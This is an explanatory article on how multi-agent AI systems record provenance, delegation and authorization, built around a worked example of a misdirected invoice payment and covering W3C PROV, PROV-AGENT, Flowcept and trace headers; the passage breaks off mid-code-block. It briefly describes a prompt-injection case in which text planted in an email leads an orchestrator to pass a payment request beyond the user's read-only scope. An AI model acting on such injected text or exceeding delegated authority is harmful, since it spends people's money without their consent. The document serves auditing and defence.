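# How multi-agent AI systems record what their agents did: provenance models, traces, and whether they show who authorized what

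## What must a record of a multi-agent run be able to show?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide one task among themselves. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that companies in finance, healthcare and information technology already run such agents on real transactions, mostly without continuous human supervision. When something goes wrong, people have to reconstruct the events from whatever operations, messages, access decisions and approvals the software recorded. How much they can reconstruct depends on which of these the software's designers chose to keep and whether the designers linked the records to one another.

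Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes an agent as an AI model that works out for itself how to carry out a task, whereas an ordinary program follows a fixed script. The agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and adjusts, and repeats this until the task is finished or it needs a person's input. For example, an agent filing receipts from a business trip might transcribe a photograph of each one, pick out the amount and the vendor, and submit the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might ask whether it may look up the company's policy before it tries again.

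The model only produces output such as text. To affect anything else, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software such as a mailbox or a payment service. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result. In larger jobs, one agent, called the orchestrator, receives the task, splits it up and gives the parts to other agents, called subagents.

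Every action draws on the authority of at least one principal, which can be a person, organization or agent. Agents can be principals for other agents. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives an orchestrator the role of user or operator toward its own subagents, so they take instructions from it. The orchestrator treats whatever they send back as information to weigh, not as instructions.

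### An invoice for 4,800 euros

Maya, an accounts clerk, asks an orchestrator to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,800 euros and sets a limit of 5,000. The orchestrator has a mail agent look for the supplier's bank details, and the mail agent finds them in an email. The orchestrator then passes the amount and the account number to a payment agent, which calls a tool named `send_payment`. The transfer goes through. Later the supplier asks where the money is, and the account turns out to belong to someone else.

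Nothing in the run looks wrong. The invoice was real, the amount was under the limit, and the bank accepted the payment agent's credentials. But several different faults would have produced the same entry on the bank statement. Someone may have forged the email, the mail agent may have opened a genuine email from a different supplier, or one of the agents may have changed a digit while copying the number.

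*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but worse case. A user asks an orchestrator only to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Security researchers call such planted instructions prompt injection. Maya's case needs no planted instruction, because she did ask for a payment. A false account number is enough, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands in emails would find none.

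### Five questions for an investigator

Someone who has to find out what happened to the 4,800 euros would ask:

1. What ran, and in what order?
2. What information shaped each step?
3. Which agent asked which?
4. Who authorized the payment, and within what limits?
5. Did that authority still hold when the money went out?

Showing even the simplest of these, the order of events, takes more than a list of calls. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between recording that an action took place and recording enough to reconstruct it. A log entry with the name `send_payment` and a time, but no account number, shows only that the action took place. The record also needs to include failed attempts. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends a modified version after a human approves it. An auditor who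 sees only the final email cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy.

The information behind a step matters even when the run ends without an error. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) notes that, for agents in general, an auditor may need to trace where an action's parameters came from even when the action looks correct and compliant. Maya's payment used the right tool and the right amount, but one parameter was wrong, and explaining the mistake requires knowing how that number reached the payment agent.

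Records tend to omit intermediate steps in which one agent delegated a task to another. Nian and colleagues imagine a log that contains one agent's call to an outside service but omits that a different agent had handed it the task. A reader can see which agent made the call but can't trace responsibility any further back. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into agent systems, similarly warns against summaries that condense the work of several agents into a statement that "the agent" decided something, since the reader can then no longer tell whether an agent made the decision alone or another party delegated it to that agent.

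Suppose the company's rule is that no agent may pay more than the requester allowed. An auditor with a complete list of transfers, including the one for 4,800 euros, still cannot apply the rule unless someone also recorded the 5,000-euro limit. Nian and colleagues state this formally, in what they acknowledge is a simple result. Checking a record against a machine-checkable policy has three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or undecidable. If a field that the policy requires is missing from every step that could have supplied it, the outcome is undecidable, however many events the log contains. More logging of the same kind therefore does not help, and the designers have to decide beforehand to record the limit.

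Authority can also lapse between the request and the act. Suppose Maya cancels the request because the supplier has withdrawn the invoice, but the payment agent is already at work and sends the money anyway. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe related hazards: a subagent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan, an approval can change while an action waits in a queue, and a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. Surapani and colleagues note that an access token, the digital pass that a program presents to a service, can still be valid when the task is over, so its expiry date doesn't reliably show when the authority ended. An investigator needs the times of Maya's authorization, any withdrawal, and the payment, recorded by clocks that agree.

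Nian and colleagues list an auditor's questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Much of this list overlaps with the five questions above, and every answer depends on whether the evidence is trustworthy. But in Maya's case, treating authorization as part of policy compliance could miss an unauthorized payment. If company policy lets agents pay any invoice under 5,000 euros without a second signature, an agent could pay an invoice that nobody had asked it to pay without breaking any written rule.

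### Who passed on power, and where the content came from

The five questions concern two different kinds of link, and it is easy to run them together because both join the same agents. Surapani and colleagues propose keeping two graphs, that is, two sets of points joined by arrows. Their "principal and delegation graph" traces who holds authority and who passed it to whom. Their "information and provenance graph" traces where content came from and where it can go. For Maya's payment the graph of authority looks like this:

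```
employer     -> Maya                            may pay suppliers' invoices
Maya         -> orchestrator                    pay this invoice, 5,000 euros at most
orchestrator -> mail agent    -> mailbox        read messages
orchestrator -> payment agent -> send_payment   pay 4,800 euros
```

And this is the graph of information:

```
Maya           -> orchestrator                              invoice, amount, limit
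email's sender -> mailbox -> mail agent -> orchestrator     account number
orchestrator   -> payment agent -> send_payment             account number, amount
```

Surapani and colleagues start the chain of authority with the human user, followed by the operator, the organization that configures the agents. When the user is an employee, it seems more natural to start with the employer, since Maya can pass on only the authority the company gave her. Surapani and colleagues also say that in a well-formed system, authority narrows at each step down. For example, the orchestrator has a limit of 5,000 euros and gives the payment agent 4,800. The graph of authority can also branch, as it does here, and in other systems branches merge again.

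The person who sent the email appears only in the graph of information. Nobody gave that person any power over the company's money, yet their message determined where the money went. The mailbox appears in both graphs because the mail agent has authority to read it and it contains content that an outsider wrote. Surapani and colleagues see this overlap as the root of prompt injection. They think a system that decides whether to allow a tool call should check one graph for what authority is available and the other for whether the content behind the proposed action is entitled to trigger it.

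It was reasonable for the email to have some influence, because Maya gave no account number and the orchestrator had to get one from somewhere. Zhou and Zhang say that a retrieved document may supply facts, and a trusted directory may supply evidence about who the authorized recipient is, but neither can approve anything merely by entering the agent's context. On that view, an email can count as evidence of a supplier's account number. The company's rules determine whether it is good enough evidence for a payment of 4,800 euros when the company might have a checked list of suppliers' accounts. An investigator can apply those rules only if the record identifies the email as the source of the account number.

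### Delegation and authorization

Delegation is one party giving another the authority to act for it, within stated or implied limits. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that it assigns responsibility and authority as well as work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, model it on contract law, with a delegator, a delegate and conditions under which the arrangement holds. For example, an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent operates inside the company network.

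Authorization is permission for a particular action, granted by a party entitled to grant it. The word has other meanings in the literature. Ibrahim and Li use it to mean determining whether a principal may perform an action on a resource. Zhou and Zhang use it as another name for a task grant, which hands part of the user's authority to an agent and is therefore delegation in the sense above. They call explicit consent to a sensitive operation an approval.

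Delegation and authorization can each exist without the other. Suppose Maya's employer requires someone to call the supplier before anyone pays into a new account, and nobody called. Maya delegated the task in good faith, but the payment lacked authorization because she could not waive her employer's rule. The payment would also have lacked authorization if the payment agent had tried to send 5,200 euros.

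If the payment agent had only prepared the transfer, and Maya had opened the bank's app, checked the details and approved it herself, she would have authorized the payment without delegating the power to pay.

Neither follows from the fact that the agent was able to make the call. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from what it is authorized to do. Many companies blur this distinction. In survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9 percent of organizations treat agents as principals with their own identities, and 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys, secret strings that give any program holding them access to a service. If the payment agent used such a key, the bank could tell that a holder of the key had made the call, but not whether the call was for Maya, a colleague or nobody.

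Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for the general problem that a service can verify its caller, but no one can trace the call back to a task that a human authorized. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the company Strata, in which 28 percent of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack such accountability. The figure does not establish this, because an organization that can trace its agents in most but not all of its environments also falls outside the 28 percent.

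Maya's instruction specifies the amount but not which account to pay, which sources the agents may rely on, or whether the orchestrator may hand the job to others. According to Surapani and colleagues, people typically state a goal and the model infers the chain of operations. Part of the delegation is therefore implied, and an investigator who wants to know its limits has to interpret a sentence of ordinary language, if the software kept it.

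*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists authorization, access delegation, logging and the tracking of data flows as separate areas of work. The paper raises the question of how to bind an agent's actions back to a human's authorization but does not answer it. The project is still collecting comments, according to its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published by the institute's cybersecurity center, NCCoE (which uses "SI", for "super intelligence", to mean AI).

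Provenance research covers the history of data, which helps readers judge whether to trust a result. Its common vocabulary is the PROV model of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Performance monitoring is a separate tradition that records timed operations as spans and joins them into traces, which engineers use to find which part of a system was slow or failed.

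## How does the W3C PROV model record agents' work, and how has it been extended to AI agents?

PROV is a general vocabulary for describing how things such as datasets, web pages and bank transfers came about. Surapani and colleagues trace it to an earlier scheme, the Open Provenance Model. Its main document, *PROV-DM*, became a W3C Recommendation, the consortium's term for a finished standard, on 30 April 2013. The working group behind it finished the same year, according to Dublin Core, an organization that maintains metadata standards, though W3C still tracks errata. PROV is therefore about a decade older than agents built on language models and has no terms made for them.

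The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, an email or an account number. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. People, organizations and running software can all be agents, so Maya, her employer and the payment agent all qualify. An agent can also be an entity, so a record can describe where the payment agent came from, including its vendor and version history.

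Because an entity has fixed aspects, a thing that changes can be recorded as several entities. In W3C's example, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can be two entities. Similarly, a company's list of suppliers' accounts would be one entity before an edit and another after it. If the record has a single "supplier list" entity for both versions, an investigator can't tell which version an agent read.

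### The payment in PROV-N

PROV-N is a human-readable notation for PROV statements. A record of Maya's payment might start by listing everyone and everything involved. The prefix `prov` marks terms that W3C defined, and `ex` marks attributes specific to this example.

```
agent(employer,      [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
agent(maya,          [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(orchestrator,  [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
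agent(mail_agent,    [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(payment_agent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(sender)

entity(request,    [ex:amount=4800, ex:limit=5000])
entity(email)
entity(account_no, [prov:value="7731"])
entity(order,      [ex:amount=4800, ex:account="7731"])
entity(transfer,   [ex:amount=4800, ex:account="7731"])

activity(find_account,  2026-12-01T10:00:05, 2026-12-01T10:00:20)
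activity(prepare_order, 2026-12-01T10:00:21, 2026-12-01T10:00:30)
activity(send_payment,  2026-12-01T10:00:31, 2026-12-01T10:00:33)
```

The `request` is Maya's instruction, and the `order` is the message in which the orchestrator gives the payment agent an amount and an account number. The `sender` has no type because nobody knows yet who wrote the email. Each activity has a start time and an end time, both optional. The example leaves out the orchestrator's message to the mail agent for brevity.

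The next lines describe how the data moved:

```
used(find_account, email)
wasGeneratedBy(account_no, find_account)
wasDerivedFrom(account_no, email, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])

used(prepare_order, request)
used(prepare_order, account_no)
wasGeneratedBy(order, prepare_order)
wasDerivedFrom(order, request)
wasDerivedFrom(order, account_no)

used(send_payment, order)
wasGeneratedBy(transfer, send_payment)
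wasInformedBy(send_payment, prepare_order)
```

`used` means that an activity began using an entity, and `wasGeneratedBy` means that an activity finished producing one. The mail agent's search used the email and generated the account number. The orchestrator's step used that number and Maya's request, and generated the order. The tool call used the order and generated the transfer.

`wasDerivedFrom` links an entity to an earlier one that affected it. Whoever writes the record has to assert this link separately because, as W3C cautions, an activity can use one entity and generate another without the second being derived from the first. The subtype `prov:Quotation` records that the mail agent copied the number from the email. A longer form of the relation also names the activity, the use and the generation, so a reader can tell, for example, which argument of a function the earlier entity filled.

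`wasInformedBy` connects two activities when one used something the other generated, without naming that thing. In W3C's example, a driver pays a fine after a government agency enforces the traffic rules, and the unnamed thing may be the ticket. The line is redundant in Maya's case because the record already includes the order. It would be useful if the company had not kept the message but knew that the orchestrator had sent the payment agent something.

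W3C's companion document, PROV-CONSTRAINTS, defines what can be inferred from PROV statements, and under its rules `wasInformedBy` is not transitive. Suppose the orchestrator used output from the mail agent's search, and the payment agent used output from the orchestrator's step. It doesn't follow that anything from the search reached the payment agent, because the orchestrator might have passed on only the amount.

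All of these relations point backward in time. An investigator can start at `transfer` and trace it back to the tool call that generated it, then to the order, the account number and the email. The record also contains the number, so she can compare the copies. If the email has 7731 and the order has 7713, one of the agents changed the number. If they match, either the email was false or the mail agent picked the wrong one. PROV cannot show which, but the record identifies the email she needs to examine.

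The remaining lines concern responsibility:

```
wasAttributedTo(request, maya)
wasAttributedTo(email, sender)

wasAssociatedWith(find_account, mail_agent)
wasAssociatedWith(prepare_order, orchestrator)
wasAssociatedWith(send_payment, payment_agent)

actedOnBehalfOf(mail_agent, orchestrator, find_account)
actedOnBehalfOf(payment_agent, orchestrator, send_payment)
actedOnBehalfOf(orchestrator, maya, send_payment)
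actedOnBehalfOf(maya, employer, send_payment)
```

`wasAttributedTo` ascribes an entity to an agent, which is useful when the activity that produced the entity is unknown or irrelevant. `wasAssociatedWith` assigns an agent some responsibility for an activity.

An association can also name a plan, an entity representing the steps that an agent intended to take. W3C does not prescribe a plan's form, so the orchestrator's list of subtasks could be one. Comparing the plan with the recorded activities can expose an omission. For example, the plan might include a step for the payment agent to check the account number against the supplier list, while the record contains no such check. If an association names no plan, there may have been none, or one that nobody identified.

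PROV can also record who wrote a record. A bundle is a named set of statements that is itself an entity, so it can have an author and a creation time. Maya's company could write one bundle about the mailbox, and an outside firm that runs the payment agent could write another about the transfer. Merging them produces a new bundle derived from both. An investigator can then see who vouches for which statement, provided the attributions are accurate. But the consistency checks in PROV-CONSTRAINTS treat each bundle separately, so they would not detect a contradiction between the two firms' accounts unless someone merged the bundles first.

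### Acting on someone's behalf

W3C defines delegation as giving an agent the authority and responsibility to act for someone else in a specific activity. The agent may take on this role "by itself", or another agent may assign it. The agent the delegate acts for "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work". In the notation, `actedOnBehalfOf` takes the delegate, the responsible agent and, optionally, an activity and attributes.

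In one of W3C's examples, a student publishes a web page about an academic department, and both the student and the department can count as agents associated with the activity. It may not matter which student published the page, but it may matter a great deal that the department told the student to do it. In a longer version, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for the department chair, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but W3C deliberately doesn't specify how much responsibility each one bears. So the links in Maya's record would not help a court decide whether her employer or the payment agent's vendor should cover the loss.

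The words "by itself" in the definition let an agent assign authority to itself, and W3C says the relation covers "altruistic initiative" by the representative as well as contracts. Suppose the payment agent had found the invoice in a shared folder and paid it without being asked, to save Maya a late fee. The statement `actedOnBehalfOf(payment_agent, maya, send_payment)` would fit W3C's description, just as it would if she had ordered the payment in writing.

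Attributes can distinguish such cases. In an example with a programmer, a researcher and a funder, W3C labels one link "line-management" and another "contract". But PROV does not define these terms, which W3C calls domain specific, so another company's software may not recognize them.

W3C's rules allow only modest inferences from a delegation statement. For example, `actedOnBehalfOf(orchestrator, maya, send_payment)` implies that the orchestrator and Maya were both associated with the payment, and that Maya influenced the orchestrator. The two associations may involve different plans, so the statement doesn't show that the orchestrator was carrying out what Maya had in mind. It also doesn't show that Maya was entitled to give the order or that the orchestrator kept to it. W3C provides no rule for combining the links from the payment agent up to the employer, which affects whether they amount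 to a full chain of delegation.

The optional activity is important because without it, `actedOnBehalfOf(orchestrator, maya)` implies only that the orchestrator acted for Maya in some activity, which could have been last month's invoice. In December 2012 Timothy Lebo, one of the editors of PROV's ontology for the web, asked on W3C's mailing list whether naming the activity implied that the delegate was associated with it and, if not, why the format permitted the argument. Under the finished rules, naming the activity implies that both the delegate and the agent it acted for were associated with it.

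A delegation statement has no field for time, so the company can write the same statement whether Maya approved the payment before it was made or a week afterward to protect a colleague.

### Limits, expiry and consent

W3C gave PROV's relations names in the past tense because they express what happened, as opposed to what may or will happen. Permission concerns what may happen, so it isn't surprising that PROV has little to offer for recording its terms:

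| What authority needs | Closest feature of PROV | What PROV does not define |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (which actions) | The activity named in a delegation statement | A class of permitted actions |
| Limit (how much, on what conditions) | None | Any field for amounts or conditions |
| Expiry (until when) | Invalidation of an entity, with an optional time | A time on the delegation itself |
| Revocation (who withdrew it) | Invalidation by a named activity | A way to end a delegation |
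| Proof of consent | Attribution of a request to a person | A signature or other evidence that the person made it |

Users can fill these gaps themselves. W3C encourages people to specialize the model for their own fields, and a company could add `ex:limit=5000` to a delegation statement, as the example above does for Maya's request. But W3C doesn't define what attributes outside its own namespace mean. Another vendor's program could read the number but be unable to determine whether it is in euros, or whether it applies to each payment or to each day. A PROV validator would not compare the limit with the 4,800 euros paid.

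A shared extension can give such attributes an agreed meaning, at least among those who adopt it. For example, ADAPT Centre's *The GDPR Provenance ontology* (2017) adds terms for consent and for handling personal data under the EU's data protection law. Unlike PROV, which describes only the past, it also covers how things should happen.

Another option is to treat the permission as an entity. W3C does something close to this in a worked example about its own publishing process. The record there includes the requests that have to precede a publication, some of them archived emails, so that auditors can check whether staff followed the rules. Maya's permission could have an entry of the same kind. Suppose she withdraws it while the orchestrator is still preparing the order:

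```
entity(grant, [ex:action="send_payment", ex:limit=5000, ex:currency="EUR"])
wasAttributedTo(grant, maya)
wasInvalidatedBy(grant, withdrawal, 2026-12-01T10:00:25)
used(send_payment, grant, 2026-12-01T10:00:31)
```

The payment agent relies on the permission six seconds after Maya has withdrawn it, but a PROV validator would accept these lines. Although W3C's rules forbid using an entity after its invalidation, validators ignore clock times when they check the order of events, because times from different sources may not be comparable. The validator would infer that the payment agent used the permission no later than Maya withdrew it, which is the opposite of what happened. An application may flag the inconsistent times but does not have to.

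Designers can avoid this problem by recording the text of Maya's permission as one entity and the permission while it was in force as another. W3C similarly notes that a voucher can still exist after the offer has expired. The withdrawal would invalidate only the permission in force, and the payment agent would have used the text. An investigator could then compare the times and see that the agent acted too late. This works only if the designers anticipated revocation and every program that writes to the record follows the same convention.

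### PROV-AGENT

Plain PROV treats an AI agent as running software and has no terms for prompts, model calls or tools. Researchers had adapted PROV to multi-agent systems before language models became common. Davis and colleagues worked on provenance for multi-agent models in 2017, and in 2020 Friedman and colleagues used provenance to interpret how multiple agents analyze information. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) note that these efforts came too early to cover the core concepts of today's AI agents, and propose an extension that covers them.

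According to the PROV-AGENT paper, some agent frameworks record prompts and responses but keep them apart from the rest of the workflow, so an engineer can read a model's answer but can't easily trace which later steps depended on it. PROV-AGENT is meant to put prompts, responses and the rest of the workflow in one graph. It borrows some terms from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach tools and data.

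The extension adds subclasses to PROV's three types. `AIAgent` is a kind of agent. `Campaign`, `Workflow`, `Task`, `AgentTool` and `AIModelInvocation` are kinds of activity. An `AgentTool` is one execution of a tool by an agent, and an `AIModelInvocation` is one call to a model. The entities include prompts, responses and domain data such as measurements. They also include scheduling data, which covers where a task ran, and telemetry such as processor use.

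PROV's ordinary relations connect these pieces. A model invocation uses a prompt and an entry describing the model, its provider and its settings. It generates a response, which the record attributes to the agent. `wasAssociatedWith` connects a tool execution to the agent, and `wasInformedBy` connects the execution to the model invocations it drew on. For Maya's payment, the record would then also include the prompt that gave the payment agent's model the account number and the response that contained the `send_payment` call.

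Souza and colleagues built the model into Flowcept, an open-source system that collects provenance from scientific workflows while they run. When a server that offers tools through MCP starts, Flowcept creates an `AIAgent` with an identifier and a name. The programmer marks each tool with a decorator, a line of code that wraps a function in extra behavior. Each time the tool runs, the decorator records its inputs and outputs and links them to the agent. The programmer also sends model prompts through a wrapper, which records the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature. A central service converts everything to the extended PROV format and stores it in a database.

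How Flowcept captures data affects what an investigator could learn. According to Flowcept's *Provenance Capture Methods*, the software stores a function's inputs under their parameter names, so the account number would appear under a name like `account`. Outputs get generic names unless the programmer supplies better ones. If the function fails, Flowcept still writes a record with the error message. But if someone has switched off instrumentation in the settings, the function runs normally and leaves no record. A programmer can also choose to drop particular inputs, such as very large ones.

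### The 3D-printing demonstration

Souza and colleagues demonstrate PROV-AGENT on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data on each layer as it is printed. A physics model on a supercomputer uses the data to explore how different control settings would affect the coming layers, and another program scores the options. An agent then asks a language model, GPT-4o, to choose among them. Each decision feeds into the decision for the next layer, and a print can have thousands of layers, so an early mistake can affect many later ones.

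The setup was only partly in place. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the authors ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the planned one. They give five examples:

1. What is the complete lineage of an agent's decision, back to the first input?
2. What did the agent decide for layer 2, which scores did it have to choose from, and what was its reasoning?
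3. What were the prompt and the response behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision influence later activities?
5. Where did erroneous data originate, and how did they spread?

The lineage query traces a decision back to the tool execution that generated it, then to the scores, the simulation's results and the decision for the previous layer. It continues through the physics model to the sensor data and the experiment's original setup. The query about later influence follows the links forward, from one decision to the next, until the last layer.

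Maya's company could use the same queries. A backward search from the transfer would lead to the email, and a forward search from the email would find any other payments to the same account. None of the five queries shows who allowed the agent to act. That makes sense in a laboratory where nobody disputes that the agent may choose print settings.

The demonstration shows that one graph can connect sensor readings, model calls and decisions so that someone can search it in both directions. The paper does not compare this graph with ordinary logs or another provenance system, and it does not report how often the queries lead to the right cause or how much the recording slows the workflow. The search for errors also starts from a decision that someone has already identified as wrong, so the graph does not help an engineer notice the bad layer in the first place.

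In the paper's sample code, the tool calls the language model to assess some scores, whereas in Maya's run the model's output triggers the tool. `wasInformedBy` fits both, since in each case the tool execution uses something that the model produced. An investigator therefore can't determine from the relation alone whether the model triggered the action or only supplied information to a program that was already running.

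### Whether PROV-AGENT records delegation

Souza and colleagues describe five relations: `used`, `wasGeneratedBy`, `wasInformedBy`, `wasAttributedTo` and `wasAssociatedWith`. Flowcept's *Data Schemas* lists the same five. PROV's delegation relation, `actedOnBehalfOf`, appears in neither text. Since PROV-AGENT extends PROV, a developer could add delegation statements without breaking anything, but the published design concerns data flow and which agent did what.

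Flowcept's records do contain something related. Flowcept's *Task Data Schema* includes a field for the agent that executed a task and another for the agent that sent it. With some of its fields filled in, a record of Maya's payment might look like this:

```
activity_id:      send_payment
subtype:          agent_tool
agent_id:         payment_agent
source_agent_id:  orchestrator
user:             maya
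used:             {account: "7731", amount: 4800}
generated:        {result: "accepted"}
started_at:       1796119231.0
status:           FINISHED
```

This shows which agent asked which other agent, one of the five questions an investigator would have. The `user` field holds whoever "executed or triggered the task", and Flowcept's *Workflow Data Schema* has a similar field for whoever launched or owns the whole run. If the agents run under a shared service account, these fields might name that account instead of Maya. There is no dedicated field for a scope, a limit or a permission. A developer could put the 5,000 euros in the free-form field for custom metadata, but this has the same drawback as a custom attribute in PROV.

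Flowcept's storage format also simplifies the graph. In the paper, a separate `wasInformedBy` link runs from each tool execution to the model calls that informed it. According to Flowcept's documentation, the software expresses this relation through the agent's identifier, so a query can gather all of one agent's tasks. The documentation also reverses the relation, describing a tool execution as informing a model call. If the payment agent had made ten model calls and three payments that day, a shared identifier would not show which call produced which payment. Flowcept's fields for parent tasks and dependencies could show this if the developer's code fills them in.

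### Searching the records, and newer designs

A graph with thousands of layers is hard to read, and most people cannot write database queries. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that the same group added to turn plain-language questions into structured queries. The full set of records is more text than a language model can take in at once, so the system gives the model a running summary of which tasks exist, their inputs and outputs, and how data move between them. The model writes a query and the database executes it, so the prompt doesn't have to grow with the number of records.

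The group tested LLaMA, GPT, Gemini and Claude models on different types of query, tried the agent on a computational chemistry workflow, and found that it could give accurate answers when they tuned the prompts and supplied the right context. They compared the model's query, or the result it returned, with an expected answer, using fixed rules or another language model as the judge. They note that a language model judge can also hallucinate, so people should still check. An investigator who asks about Maya's payment in plain language should likewise check the query as well as the answer, since a query that omits the mail agent's tasks could return a history that looks complete but lacks the crucial step.

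A later version of Flowcept, 1.0.3, has a web interface with a chat window and can also serve other assistants, such as Codex and Claude Code, through MCP, according to Flowcept's *Runtime provenance for distributed scientific and AI workflows*. The sample questions in its documentation are about which activity took the longest, which input files were larger than 100 MB and what the lineage of a selected model is.

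Detailed records can become too large to use easily. Surapani and colleagues warn that a workflow with dozens of calls, several subagents and searches over thousands of documents produces a graph that takes a lot of computation to query while the agents are running. Among other remedies, they suggest keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for low-risk ones. That could lose important detail in a case like Maya's, where the false account number came from an email. Sending 4,800 euros is clearly high-risk, but reading an email looks harmless, so a system that judged each action separately would have kept full details of the payment and only a summary of the email step that explains it.

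*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works and proposes its own graph, which draws partly on PROV. The graph's "evidence units" and "execution units" roughly correspond to PROV's entities and activities, but it has separate relations for evidence that supports a conclusion and information that merely influenced it. PROV's `wasDerivedFrom` doesn't make this distinction. The email influenced Maya's payment, and a record in this graph could show separately whether it was good evidence of the supplier's account number. The survey also found that none of the benchmarks in its catalog tests a complete chain of provenance, so it is hard to check claims about how well such records work in practice, for both PROV-AGENT and its competitors.

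*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, records the path from a model call through tools, decisions and human involvement to the resulting events. It is not meant to cover everything that happens on the computer, but it checks whether its records are complete and identifies missing evidence. Its graph of evidence never counts as a credential that authorizes an action. In Maya's case, a complete record that she had asked for a payment would not by itself authorize the payment agent to send the money.

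## How does distributed tracing connect one agent's work to another's?

Distributed tracing follows one request through all the programs that help to answer it. Google needed this for services such as web search. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a query that goes to hundreds of servers, each searching part of the index, and to other systems for advertisements, spelling, images and news. Thousands of machines may work on it. If the results arrive late, an engineer may not know which services took part, let alone which one was slow. Other teams wrote most of the services, and the delay may come from an unrelated application on the same machines.

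Each program can log the messages it receives and sends, but someone has to work out which entries in different logs belong to the same request. Some earlier tools inferred this statistically. Google's Dapper gives each request an identifier, which every program that handles the request records and passes on. Almost all of Google's programs used the same few libraries to communicate, so the Dapper team put the tracing code in those libraries, and most developers didn't have to do anything. Out of thousands of applications, only 40 in C++ and 33 in Java needed developers to pass the identifiers along by hand. Agents from different vendors share much less code, so tracing them depends on agreed formats.

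Google's engineers mostly used Dapper to find delays. One team estimated that Dapper's data had helped it make its ad review service about a hundred times faster. The traces were less useful for explaining a delay. For example, a request might be slow because it was waiting behind others in a queue, which its own trace would not show. For privacy reasons, Dapper recorded the names of the procedures that programs called but not the data they sent, unless a developer added it. A similar trace of Maya's payment would include the call to `send_payment` but not the account number.

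### Spans and their parents

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides libraries and formats for monitoring software, uses a model similar to Dapper's. The basic record is the span, which describes one timed operation. The span for the payment agent's tool call might look like this, with made-up attribute names:

```
trace_id:    7c1e0d5a9b3f4e2688a4d1c7f05b2e93
span_id:     f6c82e5d0794b13a
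parent_id:   e5739c04fa1b62d8
name:        send_payment
start:       2026-12-01T10:00:31Z
end:         2026-12-01T10:00:33Z
status:      unset
attributes:  {amount: 4800, currency: "EUR"}
events:      [{time: 2026-12-01T10:00:32Z, name: "transfer accepted"}]
```

All spans in a trace share the same trace identifier, while the span identifier is unique to this operation. The parent identifier is the span identifier of the operation that led to this one, which here is the payment agent's work on the invoice. A span without a parent is a root span. Attributes are named values that describe the whole operation, and events mark particular moments within it.

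A span's status can be unset, OK or error, and software usually leaves it unset if nothing has failed. Maya's trace would contain no errors, because every program finished its operation and the bank accepted the transfer. A search for failed spans would miss the payment to the wrong account.

### Following one header from agent to agent

For spans from different programs to join up, each program has to tell the next one which trace it is working on. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) standardizes how to do this over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The calling program adds a header named `traceparent` to its request. When the orchestrator contacts the payment agent, it sends:

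```
traceparent: 00-7c1e0d5a9b3f4e2688a4d1c7f05b2e93-a1f09c3e5b7d2846-01
```

The dashes separate four fields, all written in hexadecimal digits:

| Field | Length | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | 2 digits | `00` | Version of the format |
| trace-id | 32 digits | `7c1e…2e93` | The whole trace |
| parent-id | 16 digits | `a1f09c3e5b7d2846` | The caller's current span |
| trace-flags | 2 digits | `01` | The caller may have recorded this request |

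`a1f09c3e5b7d2846` identifies the orchestrator's own span. The field is called "parent-id" because that span becomes the parent of whatever span the payment agent creates. The flag is only a recommendation to record the request, and the receiver can decide otherwise.

The payment agent keeps the trace identifier and creates a span of its own, `e5739c04fa1b62d8`, with the orchestrator's span as its parent. When it calls the tool, it creates another span, `f6c82e5d0794b13a`, below that one. It then sends the payment service a new value:

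```
traceparent: 00-7c1e0d5a9b3f4e2688a4d1c7f05b2e93-f6c82e5d0794b13a-01
```

Only the parent-id has changed. The payment service creates a span whose parent is the tool call, and it would replace the parent-id again if it contacted the bank's systems. No program needs a record of the whole chain, because each one records only its own spans and their parents.

A companion header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries in formats that tracing vendors choose. If the payment agent's owner uses a different tracing product from Maya's company, that product can add an entry while keeping the existing one.

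The headers contain identifiers, not the records themselves. Each program sends its finished spans to a store, separately from the request, and the store assembles them. For Maya's payment the result would be:

```
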